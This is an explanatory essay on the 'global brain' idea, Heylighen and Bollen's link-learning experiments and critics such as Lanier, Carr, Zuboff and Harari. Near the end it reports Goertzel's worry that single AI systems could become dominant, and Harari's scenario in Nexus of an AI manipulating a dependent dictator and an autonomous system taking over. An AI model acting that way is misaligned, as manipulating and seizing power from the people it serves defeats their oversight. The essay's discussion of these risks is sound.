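### A web that learns from its visitors

In the 1990s people added links to the web by hand, and nobody could know more than a tiny fraction of its millions of documents. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, proposed letting visitors improve the links by using them. They based this on Hebb's rule, under which the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when the cells are active in close succession. The link between two pages would likewise gain weight whenever someone visited one right after the other.

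The exact rules are in a companion paper. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, adjust the weights as follows when a visitor goes from page A to page B and then to page C:

- Frequency: the links A→B and B→C, which the visitor used, each gain 1.
- Transitivity: the link A→C, which would have been a shortcut, gains 0.5.
- Symmetry: the reverse links B→A and C→B each gain 0.3.

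The transitivity and symmetry rules introduce new links, and the frequency rule then adds weight to the ones that people use. No rule reduces a link's weight. A link disappears from a page when others overtake it, because each page displays only its strongest links.

Suppose a small site has pages on malaria, mosquitoes and bed nets. Each page shows one link and a "more" button that reveals the other. The link weights start at small random values. Two visitors start on the malaria page, follow the displayed link to mosquitoes and then go to bed nets. The next two press the button on the malaria page and go straight to bed nets.

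| Link | Start | After visitor 1 | After visitor 2 | After visitor 3 | After visitor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria → mosquitoes | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Malaria → nets | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Mosquitoes → nets | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Mosquitoes → malaria | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Nets → malaria | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Nets → mosquitoes | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

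After two visitors, the shortcut from malaria to nets has a weight of 1.1, although nobody has used it. Two direct visits raise it to 3.1, so it replaces the mosquito link on the malaria page. Without the transitivity bonus, it would have reached only 2.1 and stayed hidden. A fifth visitor who doesn't press the button won't find out that the malaria page once led to mosquitoes. Although no one has clicked the link on the nets page, it has changed twice, from malaria to mosquitoes and back.

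Bollen and Heylighen tried the rules on a network of the 150 most frequent English nouns. They ran the experiment twice in 1995, for a few weeks, according to Principia Cybernetica Web. Each run attracted more than 600 volunteers from the internet. A volunteer saw a word above a list of ten others, picked the one they associated with it most strongly, and moved to that word's page to choose again. Volunteers made about ten moves on average. The symmetry rule applied only in the second run.

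The starting weights were random, so the page for "mind" at first linked to table, order, figure and party. After 4,200 selections across the network, its list began with thought, idea, knowledge and view. The second run ended with nine clusters of words that mostly fit everyday categories, such as time, family life and work. At least six of that run's twenty strongest links had gained weight from transitivity or symmetry before people began to use them.

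This is decent evidence that the rules can extract common associations from many people's choices. It is weaker evidence about the web, because the volunteers knew they were supposed to choose the best association, while someone reading a web page may click on a link because it is funny or comes first. Only about one volunteer in four asked to see more than the ten words on display, which gave those ten a large advantage. The clusters from the two runs still overlapped by 76 percent, so the random starting order probably had little lasting effect, though Bollen and Heylighen considered two runs too small a sample.

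They also found what they called an attractor effect, in which words with many incoming links drew more visitors, and the visits strengthened those links further. In the first run, almost every path ended in the same cluster of related words, and words outside it stayed badly connected because hardly anyone visited them. The symmetry rule reduced the effect by creating links that led back out. Attention can therefore concentrate in a network without anyone intending it, and whoever chooses the rules can make this better or worse.

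Weighted links would also allow a different kind of search. A keyword search for "pet" and "disease" can miss a document about animals and illness. Heylighen and Bollen wanted software agents, small programs acting for a user, to search by spreading activation. An agent gives its starting page some activation, which flows along the links in proportion to their weights. Each page's total is the sum of what reaches it by different routes. If an agent put 100 points on the malaria page after the fourth visit, 58.5 would go to nets and 41.5 to mosquitoes. The mosquito page would pass 31.5 of its points on to nets, which would have collected 90 after two steps. A page can therefore rank first without containing any of the user's words. To keep agents from multiplying like viruses, copying stops once the activation falls below a threshold.

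One example is a man whose dog keeps licking the mirror. Even if nobody has written about this habit, activation could spread from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching", and so reach a document about animals that like to touch glass.

### The totalitarian objection

Heylighen and Bollen expected people's brains to become so closely connected with the web that a thought could pass through it from one user to another. They wondered whether individuals would agree to join "a system they only partially control". They thought few would want to go without its help, and that the system might help only those who supplied some knowledge in return.

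Many readers found this alarming. If society is an organism, its members are presumably its cells, and a cell has no say in what the body does. According to Heylighen, the most common objection was that the theory was a disguised argument for totalitarianism. He answered it on 3 March 2000 in *The superorganism*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web. He wrote that existing trends pointed towards more freedom, since a finer division of labour gives people more occupations to choose from, and easier transport and communication let them move and speak more freely, and he gave three reasons to expect this to continue.

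Heylighen argued that the Soviet economy lacked feedback, in which a system measures the effects of its actions and corrects them, as a thermostat does. Commands came from the top with little regard for their results, and planners could not work out how many left shoes people needed. The global brain, by contrast, would consist of feedback loops spread across the whole network and constantly adapting to circumstances.

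He also argued that as organizations come to need one another more, each finds it harder to dominate the rest. He thought global integration would restrict a Stalin or a robber baron more than it would restrict ordinary people, and that those with the most power to lose would resent it. He suggested that this might explain American distrust of the United Nations.

His last reason concerned a different fear, that nobody would rule but everybody would think alike, as the Borg do in the television series *Star Trek*. Here he used the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. A regulator is anything that tries to keep a result steady despite disturbances, and Ashby's law says that it needs enough different responses to match them. Suppose a clinic sees twelve infections that each require a different drug. If it stocks four drugs, it can cure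 at most four of the infections, however good its doctors are. More generally, let *D* be the number of disturbances and *R* the number of responses, and suppose that no response has the same result for two different disturbances. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below

*D* / *R*

The clinic treats twelve kinds of infection with only four drugs, so its patients will have at least three different outcomes. It would need twelve drugs for every patient to have the same outcome, recovery.

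Because humanity faces so many kinds of trouble, Heylighen concluded that a global organism has the best chance of survival if its members differ from one another, decide for themselves and try many strategies. If it forced them to conform, it would lose responses that it might need. He added that even an ant colony finds food most efficiently when some ants regularly leave the trails that others have laid. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) then built this idea into a model of society in which control works through the market and hierarchies decline. The model also predicts a global consensus about values, which is hard to reconcile with the case for variety.

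A government that received accurate figures every day would have plenty of feedback and could still be a dictatorship, so the argument from feedback works only against a badly informed dictatorship. Dubarle's governing machine was one version of a well-informed one.

Mutual dependence protects people if it is roughly equal. A hotel may get most of its guests through a search engine that would lose almost nothing if the hotel closed. Ten thousand hotels could bargain by threatening to leave together, but each would gain by staying listed while the others left.

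Ashby's law concerns the number of responses available, regardless of who chooses among them. A central system with a million prepared responses satisfies the law as well as a million independent people do, provided that it can tell which response each case needs. Hayek's argument about local knowledge is a better reason than Ashby's law to doubt that it could. A ruler with too few responses can also reduce the number of disturbances, for example by making people more alike. A licensing office that cannot cope with forty kinds of business could forbid thirty of them. Wiener, too, had seen people's variety as their protection. Heylighen could reply that a uniform society copes badly with new shocks. It probably does, but the Soviet Union still lasted for nearly seventy years.

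### One database instead of many servers

Heylighen assumes in his reply that control is distributed, but he and Bollen ran their own experiment with every link and weight in one program on one server. Applying all their rules to the whole web would have required browsers to report the last two pages a visitor had seen, rather than only the last one. It would also have required servers to pass this information to one another and to store links separately from the text of each page.

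In Principia Cybernetica Web's FAQ, Heylighen expected that it would be hard to get everyone to accept such a standard, for technical, economic and political reasons. He mentioned an easier route, "a huge centralized database" that would hold all the links and their weights, along with information about how millions of users browsed. He compared it to the databases of Google and the recommendation service Alexa. He thought it would probably be only a short-term solution, because it would fit poorly with the distributed nature of the global brain.

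The poor fit is a reason for Heylighen to dislike the database, but not for its owner to abandon it. A shared standard is of little use until many server owners adopt it, whereas a company can start a database by itself, and the database improves with every new user.

The FAQ's privacy protection has a similar weakness. Heylighen pointed out that the learning rules need only totals, such as how many visitors went from one page to another, not visitors' identities. A standard for anonymizing the data could keep names off the servers, while personal profiles stayed on people's own computers. But he acknowledged that no such standard existed and that many firms were already collecting data about their customers.

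By 2011 a kind of web learning was in wide use, run by companies. In an interview with Goertzel in H+ Magazine, Heylighen named recommendation systems such as those of YouTube and Amazon as one of the three technologies that had contributed most to the global brain, together with wikis and smartphones. He also called commercial secrecy "a major obstacle". Outsiders could not easily tell whether Google or Amazon ranked an item higher because its owner had paid. He strongly suspected that YouTube's recommendations could be much better, but could not prove it without knowing how they worked. Wikipedia was his example of an open approach. Its English version had more than 3 million articles by 2010, which shows that a very large store of knowledge can grow without secret rankings.

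Heylighen stressed that the global brain, meaning an intelligent web, would only give advice, so people would keep the right to decide. They would have as much or as little freedom as they wanted, just as they can take Google's first result or scroll down. Heylighen had questioned everything since he was fourteen and had little fear of becoming a slave to the system. Goertzel was less sure, because Heylighen had grown up before the system existed. He thought people who grew up with it might be less inclined to question its suggestions, and that nearly all of them might stop wanting the freedom it offered.

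Even without an owner, the global brain would be partly opaque. Heylighen expected the full list of reasons for its decisions to be too long in practice for any one person to follow, though it could give a simplified explanation with the most important factors. This did not worry him, since nobody fully understands society either and most people are fairly satisfied with life in it. However, a person who receives only the simplified explanation cannot easily check whether it leaves out something important.

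Heylighen denied that the system could have goals of its own, though Schneider (2024), in *The Emergence of Planetary-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, expects such networks to evolve them. Heylighen wrote that all the system's users controlled it, and that it would cease to exist if they stopped using it. That threat is not very strong, because he also thought the benefits of belonging would be very hard to resist. His more practical suggestion for correcting the system was a supranational body representing all users, like the World Wide Web Consortium, which could change the standards or add safeguards to the algorithms. Such a body would provide some accountability, but it would also have a degree of control over the system.

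### Hibbard's large machines

Bill Hibbard, in *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, argued that a growing global brain could not remain a network of equals. His argument starts with a network's diameter, which he defines as the average shortest distance between two of its members. If a network has *N* members and each has *k* links, the diameter is at least about

log *N* / log *k*

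If six billion people each know 200 others, the distance between two people is about 4.2 steps. This distance grows as people join the network, unless each person gets more links. Among mammals, from mice to whales, larger brains have more connections per neuron, which keeps the distance between neurons at about 2.6 steps. Hibbard thought that learning required a short distance, because a neuron has to receive feedback while the stimulus is still present.

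People cannot add connections in the same way, since they can know only about 200 others well and follow one or two conversations at a time. Machines don't have these limits, so Hibbard concluded that they must eventually be the largest nodes. He expected one intelligent server to hold conversations with nearly everyone on Earth, which would put any two people two steps apart. He also expected a monopoly, because the value of a server would grow with the square of its number of users. By that rule, a server with 60 percent of the users is worth 2.25 times as much as a rival with 40 percent.

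Short distances require some very large nodes, but there can be several. If ten servers shared the world's users and exchanged messages under a common standard, as email providers do, any two people would be at most three steps apart. The case for a monopoly depends on the value rule and on Hibbard's guess that most people would use only one server because they would have a close personal relationship with it. Hibbard also conceded that people, unlike neurons, can use memory to allow for delayed feedback, though only to a limited extent.

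Hibbard agreed with Heylighen that decentralized societies had proved more stable and efficient than centralized ones, but he noted that every society so far had consisted of human brains of roughly equal size. He argued that a machine in touch with everybody would have more influence over society's values than any person. Heylighen expected those values to come from all the users, while Hibbard thought the machines' designers could choose them.

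Hibbard thought people were right to fear such power, given how long they had struggled for a say in their society's values. He also saw an opportunity, because designers could build machines that wanted human happiness and had no selfish aims. But companies and governments would have motives to build selfish ones instead, which he called very dangerous. He proposed educating the public and recommended that the Global Brain Group take on the task. Education might help while people could still choose among several servers. But he predicted a monopoly, and an informed public would then also need some way to make the owner change the design.

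### Which would come first

In the 2011 interview, Goertzel predicted that someone, perhaps his own team, would build an AI with human-level general intelligence within a few decades. It would run on a fairly small network of computers and use the internet as a resource. At first such systems would join the global brain and make it much more intelligent. Later, some of them would leave human affairs behind.

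Heylighen thought that the knowledge on the internet mattered more than the local machine, because the machine could not solve many real-life problems without the huge amount of data that people produce. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he argued more generally that intelligence depends on a rich and constant exchange with the outside world, so it cannot develop inside a closed computer. He considered billions of people with smartphones the best senses and hands available, and concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a network that included them.

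Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, predicted a utopia within a few decades, in which the global brain would hold all the knowledge people needed to solve their problems and could supply any product or service at negligible cost. The main dangers he saw on the way were failures that spread through a tightly connected network, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of abilities through a passive life, and a backlash against rapid change. His list did not include an owner taking control of the system.

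In his response, published as *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), Goertzel congratulated Heylighen on showing that a benevolent global brain was plausible. But he found no strong argument that it was more likely than various disasters in which individual AI systems became superintelligent and dominant before a global brain could develop.

Heylighen's point about the outside world doesn't remove this doubt. Even if an AI needs what billions of people know, a company can train its system on a copy of much of what they have written, as the makers of chatbots later did, and collect new information through its own apps. The company still controls the system. Heylighen's point is an argument against a superintelligence that develops in isolation from the world, but Goertzel's early AI systems were connected to the internet from the start.

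In a later abstract, Heylighen presented his scenario as a counterweight to "endless gloom-and-doom predictions", including those about superintelligent robots. He thought these predictions overlooked the promise of self-organization. Elsewhere Goertzel comes close to agreeing with him. He writes that early AI systems will join with groups of people to form a global brain, and that this network will become superintelligent, rather than any single program or robot. However, those early AI systems would still have owners.

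## 2000 to 2019: critics of the web platforms on what people lose

Heylighen wanted a web that would learn from its visitors. Jaron Lanier, an American computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, thought that people who talked about networks in this way overlooked the people using them. He was one of several writers who, between 2000 and 2019, asked what users were losing to the web platforms. Each named a human quality that a central system might erode, though few described the central-system scenario as a whole.

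### Lanier on hidden authors

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including the beliefs that people are no more than patterns of information and that computers will soon overwhelm them. One of his arguments concerns the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. Turing took a pass as a sign that the computer had become intelligent, but Lanier pointed out that the judge might have become less intelligent instead.

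Lanier thought people were lowering themselves like this every day. Americans borrowed money they did not need because doing so improved their credit ratings, which were calculated by computer programs. A woman with enough cash for a car might take out a loan anyway and pay $400 in interest to improve her score. The program then seems to have identified a reliable borrower, but she has only learned how to raise her score. Lanier concluded that there is no difference between an autonomous machine and people giving up their responsibility. When a bank manager says that the computer refused a loan, people still chose the program and chose to obey it.

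Part of the essay is out of date. Lanier saw no evidence that people could write software that could design its own successors, and he expected bad software to hold computers back for decades. AI models now write software. His point about lowered standards gets weaker as programs improve, since users have fewer faults to overlook. His point about responsibility still applies, because someone has to answer for a refused loan however good the program is.

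Lanier (2006), in *Digital Maoism*, extended the argument from machines to crowds. His Wikipedia entry described him as a film director because he had once made a short experimental film. Whenever he had the entry corrected, somebody changed it back within a day. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The value of the web comes from particular people, and readers understand a text better if they know who wrote it and in what setting.
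2. Sites that merge or rank many people's work hide who wrote it.
3. Readers then treat the site as if it had a mind of its own, and become less critical so that it seems to make sense.
4. People therefore value individual writers less and think less carefully themselves.

Lanier's concern is the loss of authorship, which for him includes taking responsibility for what one has written. His worst example was popurls, a site that collected items from other aggregators. On 27 May 2006, newspapers led with a serious earthquake in Java. On popurls, the earthquake was no more prominent than a student's ice cream-eating record, and a possible advance in treating diabetes did not appear.

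Lanier also noticed a change in his consulting work. Clients who used to ask for his opinion now paid him the same fee to fill in surveys or edit a collective essay. He thought organizations liked this because nobody had to take the blame for a collective answer. If he was right, a global brain's decision layer could grow because officials want to avoid blame, without any machine seizing power.

Wikipedia's defenders disputed the second premise. Jimmy Wales, its co-founder, replied that individuals write the articles, using their own judgement. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who studied the site, pointed to its talk pages, where anyone can read the editors' arguments over an article, which a printed encyclopaedia keeps private. Future of the Book quotes the internet scholar Clay Shirky, who saw Wikipedia as a community that would collapse without its members' individual motives. The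 media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, in *Responses to Jaron Lanier's essay*, thought Wikipedia had merely replaced an academic elite with an elite of people with technical skills and free time. These replies defend Wikipedia well, at least for readers who open the talk pages, but they hardly apply to popurls, where only an algorithm chose what appeared.

Lanier accepted that crowds can be brilliant. He thought this was most likely when someone else sets the question, the answer can be judged by a simple result such as a number, and individuals control the quality of the information the crowd receives. His example was guessing the number of jellybeans in a jar. Suppose there are 1,000, and four students guess 600, 900, 1,100 and 1,500. They are wrong by 275 on average, but the mean of their guesses is 1,025, which is wrong by only 25 because the high and low errors nearly cancel out. If the other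 three hear the first guess and stay close to it, with 650, 700 and 750, the mean is 675 because all four guesses are too low and their errors no longer cancel out.

This is a problem for any central system that advises everyone and then learns from what they do. The more closely people follow its advice, the less their behaviour can correct it. The attractor effect in Bollen and Heylighen's word network was a mild form of the same problem.

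### The firm with the best-connected computer

After writing about the credit that authors lose, Lanier turned to money. In *The Local-Global Flip*, Lanier (2011) describes how Walmart gathered information about what could be made and moved, where and when, and who would buy it at what price. Walmart in effect became its own market instead of one trader among many. Suppliers had arranged their business around its data, so leaving was expensive and risky. Google's advertisers faced a similar problem, because a florist who stops bidding for the word "roses" gives the ad space to her closest competitor.

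In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) Lanier called such computers "Siren Servers". *Xanadu as Phalanstery*, Lucas's review of the book, explains that they gather data from a network, usually without paying for it, and that their owners use information only they have to keep the good risks and pass the bad ones to people with weaker computers. Lanier concludes that wealth collects around the largest machines while everybody else becomes less secure. He fears that people will lose their dignity as contributors who are owed something for what they supply.

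Lanier used health insurance as one of his examples, according to Publishers Weekly's *Jaron Lanier Tells Librarians Why Information Shouldn't Be Free* (2013). A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 customers. Fifty will probably need $40,000 of treatment each next year, and the other 950 will need $2,000 each, for a total of $3.9 million. If the insurer can identify the fifty and turn them away, its costs fall to $1.9 million. Patients, their families or public hospitals then have to pay for the other $2 million of treatment, which is still necessary.

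The insurer's computer and data gave it this power only because the law also let it refuse customers. Since 2014, US health insurers have had to accept customers regardless of existing illness, so an insurer with the same data can no longer simply refuse the fifty. Lucas also thinks Lanier stretches his concept too far when he applies it to political campaigns and states.

Lanier's remedy was to pay people a very small sum whenever somebody uses data they produced. The sums might disappoint them, since a company that made $10 billion a year from two billion users could give each user only $5 a year, even if it shared everything. It is also unclear who would introduce the payments. Lucas finds that Lanier leans towards an alliance of the Siren Servers, which would have to give up the arrangement that made them rich.

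Succession is another problem. In *High tech peace will need a new kind of humanism*, his acceptance speech for a German book-trade prize, Lanier observed that one man controlled Facebook and asked who might inherit that power. Even people who trust the present owner of a central system have no reason to trust an unknown heir.

In the same speech, Lanier said that automatic translation relied on scanning the work of human translators by the millions every day. Chatbots have made this argument more important. In his 2023 essay, excerpted in Longreads' *There Is No A.I* (2023), he recommends thinking of AI as "a tool, not a creature". He describes GPT-4 as a form of social collaboration, like a Wikipedia with far more data, blended by statistics. Unlike Wikipedia, which records every edit, a language model has no record of whose writing produced which sentence. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the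 Inversion of AI* (2023) records a talk in which Lanier proposes calculating which inputs most influenced a given result.

Such a calculation could help a novelist whose style a model has copied. It would be much less informative when a model combines thousands of sources into an answer that none of them contains, since each source would have only a tiny influence. For example, it would be hard to work out what Lanier is owed when chatbots defend his idea. He told one interviewer, with some amusement, that they now produce fluent defences of it because they were trained on so much writing about it, TechCentral.ie reports.

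Lanier has also compared people whose unpaid work improves "the AI" to labourers who build pyramids for a god but in practice serve an elite. On this view, talk of an autonomous global brain mainly helps the people who own and control the system. But owners can lose control of a tool, and Lanier concedes that people could design or operate AI badly enough to cause their own extinction.

### Carr on attention and practised skill

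The American writer Nicholas Carr was more concerned with how the web affects readers. In *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (2008), he described an uncomfortable sense that his mind was changing. He used to spend hours reading long stretches of prose, but now his concentration soon drifted.

Nicholas Carr's *The Shallows* (2010) suggests how reading on the web might weaken attention and understanding. Working memory holds only a few items at a time. To understand something, a reader has to move those items into long-term memory and connect them with what is already there, which Carr compares to filling a bathtub with a thimble. A book is like one tap running steadily, while a web page with links and alerts is like several running at once, so most of the water misses the thimble. Carr adds that the brain adapts to whatever it does often. He concludes that people who mostly skim get better at skimming,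 get worse at sustained attention, and make fewer connections of their own.

Carr wrote in *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* that Google treats information as a resource to mine and process efficiently, and assumes that people think better the faster they can extract the gist. He disagreed because he saw slow reading as part of thinking.

He himself wondered whether he was just a worrywart. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. In the fifteenth century, the Italian editor Hieronimo Squarciafico worried that plentiful books would make men less studious. They had a point, since few people can now recite an epic, but hardly anyone would give up libraries to regain that ability. This history is a good reason to look for gains as well as losses. But writing and print are only two cases, and the fact that both happened to turn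 out well does not show that the gains will outweigh the losses next time.

Some of Carr's critics were blunter. Bernstein (2008), in *Is Google Making Us Stupid?*, answered the title with "don't be silly". Shirky (2010), in *Clay Shirky responds to various*, granted that people who spread their attention lose some depth, as in any trade-off between width and depth. The solitary scholar and the collaborator know the world in different ways, and time spent on one kind of knowledge can't be spent on the other. A student in a town without a library may gain far more from the web than she loses in concentration, while a professor who already had the books may lose more than they gain.

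In *The Glass Cage* (2014), Carr turned from attention to skill. He argued that people acquire skills by doing difficult things repeatedly and seeing the results. Automation takes over much of that practice, so their skills fade, though they may still need them when the automation fails. One of his examples is Igloolik, an island in the Canadian Arctic, where Inuit hunters found their way by wind, snowdrifts and stars. A young hunter with satellite navigation can travel in a straight line without learning these methods, but his route may cross thin ice, and the device may freeze.

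Carr also cites an experiment by the Dutch researcher Christof van Nimwegen, in which volunteers solved a puzzle on a computer, some with helpful prompts from the software and some without. The group with prompts did better at first, but the other group overtook it. When van Nimwegen set a similar puzzle eight months later, the people who had learned without prompts solved it nearly twice as fast as the others. This is direct evidence for Carr's mechanism, though solving a puzzle is very different from practicing a profession.

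The best reply comes from aviation, which became much safer during the decades when cockpits were automated. If automation prevents ten crashes for every one caused by an out-of-practice pilot, passengers are safer overall even though pilots' skills decline, and they would be safer still if pilots practised. In January 2013 the FAA advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, and Carr favours automation that regularly returns control to the operator. Experiments since 2023 have tested whether relying on AI weakens people's abilities in a similar way.

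### Zuboff on who decides who knows

Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist who taught at Harvard Business School, shifted attention from the users to the companies in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that companies need only some of the records people leave when they use an online service to improve it. They use the rest to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers and other businesses. Competition forces them to make better predictions, and the surest way to predict what people will do is to influence it. Zuboff concludes that the companies shape people's behaviour without their knowledge, on behalf of paying customers, and so take away some of their ability to decide their own future.

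Her example is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around real streets to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses could pay to have the game send players to them, so a boy chasing a creature into a restaurant might not know that the restaurant had paid for his visit.

Zuboff's book asks who knows, who decides, and who decides who decides. It answers that the companies know, their form of business decides, and competition among them decides who decides. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (Zuboff, 2022) first asks what may be known, then "Who knows? Who decides who knows?" and "Who decides who decides who knows?" The decisions she has in mind are therefore about access to knowledge, and a company could control all of them without having the right to refuse anyone a loan or a hospital bed.

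Zuboff's *Caveat Usor* begins in 2011, when Spain's data protection agency took up ninety people's claims to a "right to be forgotten". One Spaniard had complained that a search for his name still led to a 1998 newspaper notice about the auction of his property for debt. Because of how Google ranked its results, anyone who searched for him would see the notice. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to remove such links on request if the information was no longer relevant, although the newspaper could keep its page. Google still makes the first decision on each request, but it is now accountable to regulators and courts, which can reverse that decision.

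Zuboff thinks earlier governments missed their chance to set such rules. Zuboff (2020) recalls a heated debate in 1997 at which technology executives argued that they could regulate themselves and that government intervention would be costly. A commissioner asked where to draw the line, and Zuboff thinks nobody ever did. But in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) argues that this system is not inevitable, because economic choices created it, and that democracies can therefore restrict or even outlaw it.

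The main criticism of her, made by the writer Cory Doctorow in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), is that she takes the companies' sales claims at face value. He argues that a company that sells advertising has every reason to exaggerate how well it can predict and steer people, and that a critic who repeats the claim as a warning helps to advertise it. Doctorow considers monopoly the greater danger.

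Some of the evidence supports him. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis had the auction site eBay stop buying search advertisements for its own name, and 99.5 percent of the lost clicks arrived anyway through ordinary search results. This is a weak test of advertising, since people who type "eBay" already know where they want to go. A stronger test came on the day of the 2010 congressional elections, when Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a message that encouraged them to vote and pictured friends who said they had. The political scientist Robert Bond and colleagues estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes, most through its effect on recipients' friends. That is fewer than one extra vote for every hundred recipients, which is hardly control over any individual. But a company that could choose which party's supporters saw the message might still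 change the result of a close election.

Zuboff's claim about lost autonomy is weaker if the companies predict people badly. Her complaint about unequal knowledge still applies, because the companies hold records about people that those people cannot see. An inaccurate prediction can also do a great deal of harm if someone with the authority to decide relies on it, as lenders rely on credit scores.

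### Harari on authority and central processing

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari went further than Zuboff. In *Homo Deus* (2016) he forecast that people would hand over the decisions themselves:

1. Human feelings and choices are the results of biological algorithms that evolution has shaped.
2. A computer with enough data about a person's body and behaviour could therefore come to understand her better than she understands herself.
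3. People let whatever gives better results decide for them.
4. Authority will therefore pass from human judgement to data systems.

One of his illustrations is a navigation app. At first it answers questions, like an oracle. Later it becomes an agent that drives the car. Nearly everyone comes to obey the app, simply because its advice is good. It then cannot tell every driver about an empty road, because the road would fill up. It has to send some of them another way, which means deciding who waits.

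Harari cites a study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell (2015) for his second premise. More than 86,000 volunteers completed a personality questionnaire, and a program predicted their answers from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. It needed 10 likes to do better than a colleague, 150 to do better than a family member and 300 to do better than a spouse. This comparison used the volunteers' own answers as the standard, so it could not show that the program was more accurate about the volunteers than they were about themselves. In a separate test, the program's ratings did predict a few outcomes, such as drug use, better than the volunteers' questionnaire scores did. Lanier made a more general objection on the podcast Beauty at Work, where he called it a great fallacy to imagine computers becoming smarter and smarter while people stay the same.

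The third premise is also doubtful as a general rule. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes often went back to human forecasts, even when the program had done better. Accuracy also does not by itself give someone the authority to decide; a waiter, for example, may know what a regular customer will order but still waits for her to order it.

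Harari's second argument, in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), is that AI might reverse the advantage democracies had over dictatorships in the twentieth century. He treats both systems as ways of processing information, and says democracies did better because nobody could process all the information in one place fast enough. With AI, he argues, a government that ignored privacy and put the records of a billion people into one database could train much better algorithms than one with partial records of a million.

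How much a larger database helps depends on the question, and Harari's argument is strongest for rare events and fine distinctions. If researchers want to know how many people have a condition that affects one person in ten, a random sample of a million already gives a typical error of about 0.03 percentage points. A billion records would cut this to about 0.001 points, an improvement that would hardly matter to any doctor. But for a disease that affects one person in a million, the smaller database would contain about one patient and the larger one about a thousand.

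A model trained in one place on a billion records can run in every village clinic, where a nurse can combine its advice with what she knows about the patient. Better training data therefore doesn't settle where decisions should be made. Hayek's local knowledge is also a problem for centralizing decisions, because even a billion records omit whatever nobody wrote down. Economists have since built models of when AI makes central decision-making efficient.

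In *Nexus* (2024), Harari argues that AI could also threaten dictators. Unlike Lanier, he calls AI an agent, because it can make decisions and create ideas by itself. To control a democracy, an AI system would have to influence a legislature, courts, newspapers and many officials. In a dictatorship, it might only have to manipulate one distrustful ruler who relies on it for information. Harari compares this to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him. A ruler who builds an AI system under human control to concentrate power may therefore make it easier for an autonomous one to take over.

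### Weaker, more deferential or less valued

Between them, the critics claim that people's abilities weaken, that people defer too readily to technology, and that others come to value people less. These are separate claims, and any of them can be true without the rest. A man who no longer knows a single phone number by heart has lost an ability without deferring to his phone about anything important. A newly appointed bed manager may accept every suggestion from the software on her first day, with all her skills intact. A translator who is as good as ever and ignores the machine's drafts may find that clients now offer half the fee.

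To show that a tool weakens an ability, researchers should randomly assign people to work with or without it, and later test everyone without it. For example, the group with the tool might score 90 while using it but 60 without it, while the other group scores 75. An employer who tests people only with the tool would conclude that it has improved them. Van Nimwegen's second test is the right kind of evidence because it came months later. Even a clear result would not show whether anyone still needs the ability.

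Excessive deference is harder to measure, because following advice is often sensible. If a doctor makes the right diagnosis 70 percent of the time, a program makes it 90 percent of the time, and she cannot tell which cases the program gets wrong, she does best by always following it. Overriding it in a random fifth of cases would lower her accuracy to 86 percent. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence that she defers too readily. Researchers need to count how often she follows the program when it is wrong and she would have been right on her own. They should also count how often she rejects good advice, since fixing one kind of mistake can easily increase the other.

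Tests of memory or judgement cannot show that people are valued less. Some of the evidence would be economic, such as what platforms pay the people whose work they use. In an interview with Salon, Lanier contrasted the 140,000 good middle-class jobs at the photography company Kodak with Instagram's 13 employees. The comparison is not quite fair, because Instagram relied on phones and networks that many thousands of people at other companies had built. Other evidence would concern how institutions treat people, such as whether they ask for consent or allow appeals. The remaining disagreement is moral. A society might pay translators badly and still respect them, and people who agree on every figure can disagree about what it owes them.

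The remedies differ as well. A pilot who can't land by hand needs practice without the machine, while the translator needs proper pay. OQ, the woman a German lender turned down, objected to how SCHUFA treated her. She had not lost any ability or deferred to anyone. An explanation of her score would have met much of her complaint, even if the score had stayed the same.

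## 2013 to 2026: governments join up their records and automate decisions

The companies that Zuboff criticized mostly sell their predictions to others, but a government can act on its own predictions because it already has the right to stop a benefit, demand repayment of a debt or imprison someone. When it joins up its records, it holds both the information and the decision rights.

### How a record becomes a decision

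A typical government system links the files that different offices hold on one person, scores the combined file, flags it if the score passes a threshold, and acts on the flag.

Linking records is easy if every file carries the same identity number. Without one, a program has to compare names and dates of birth, and people share both more often than one might expect. If 10,000 women called Maria Garcia were born evenly over eighty years, about 1,700 pairs of them would share a full date of birth. The score may come from a statistical model or from a simple rule, such as flagging anyone whose tax return shows more income than they reported to the benefits office. The harm from a mistake depends largely on what happens after the flag. A wrong flag wastes five minutes if a clerk telephones to ask a question, but if it stops a family's rent money, they may lose their home before anybody has read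 the file.

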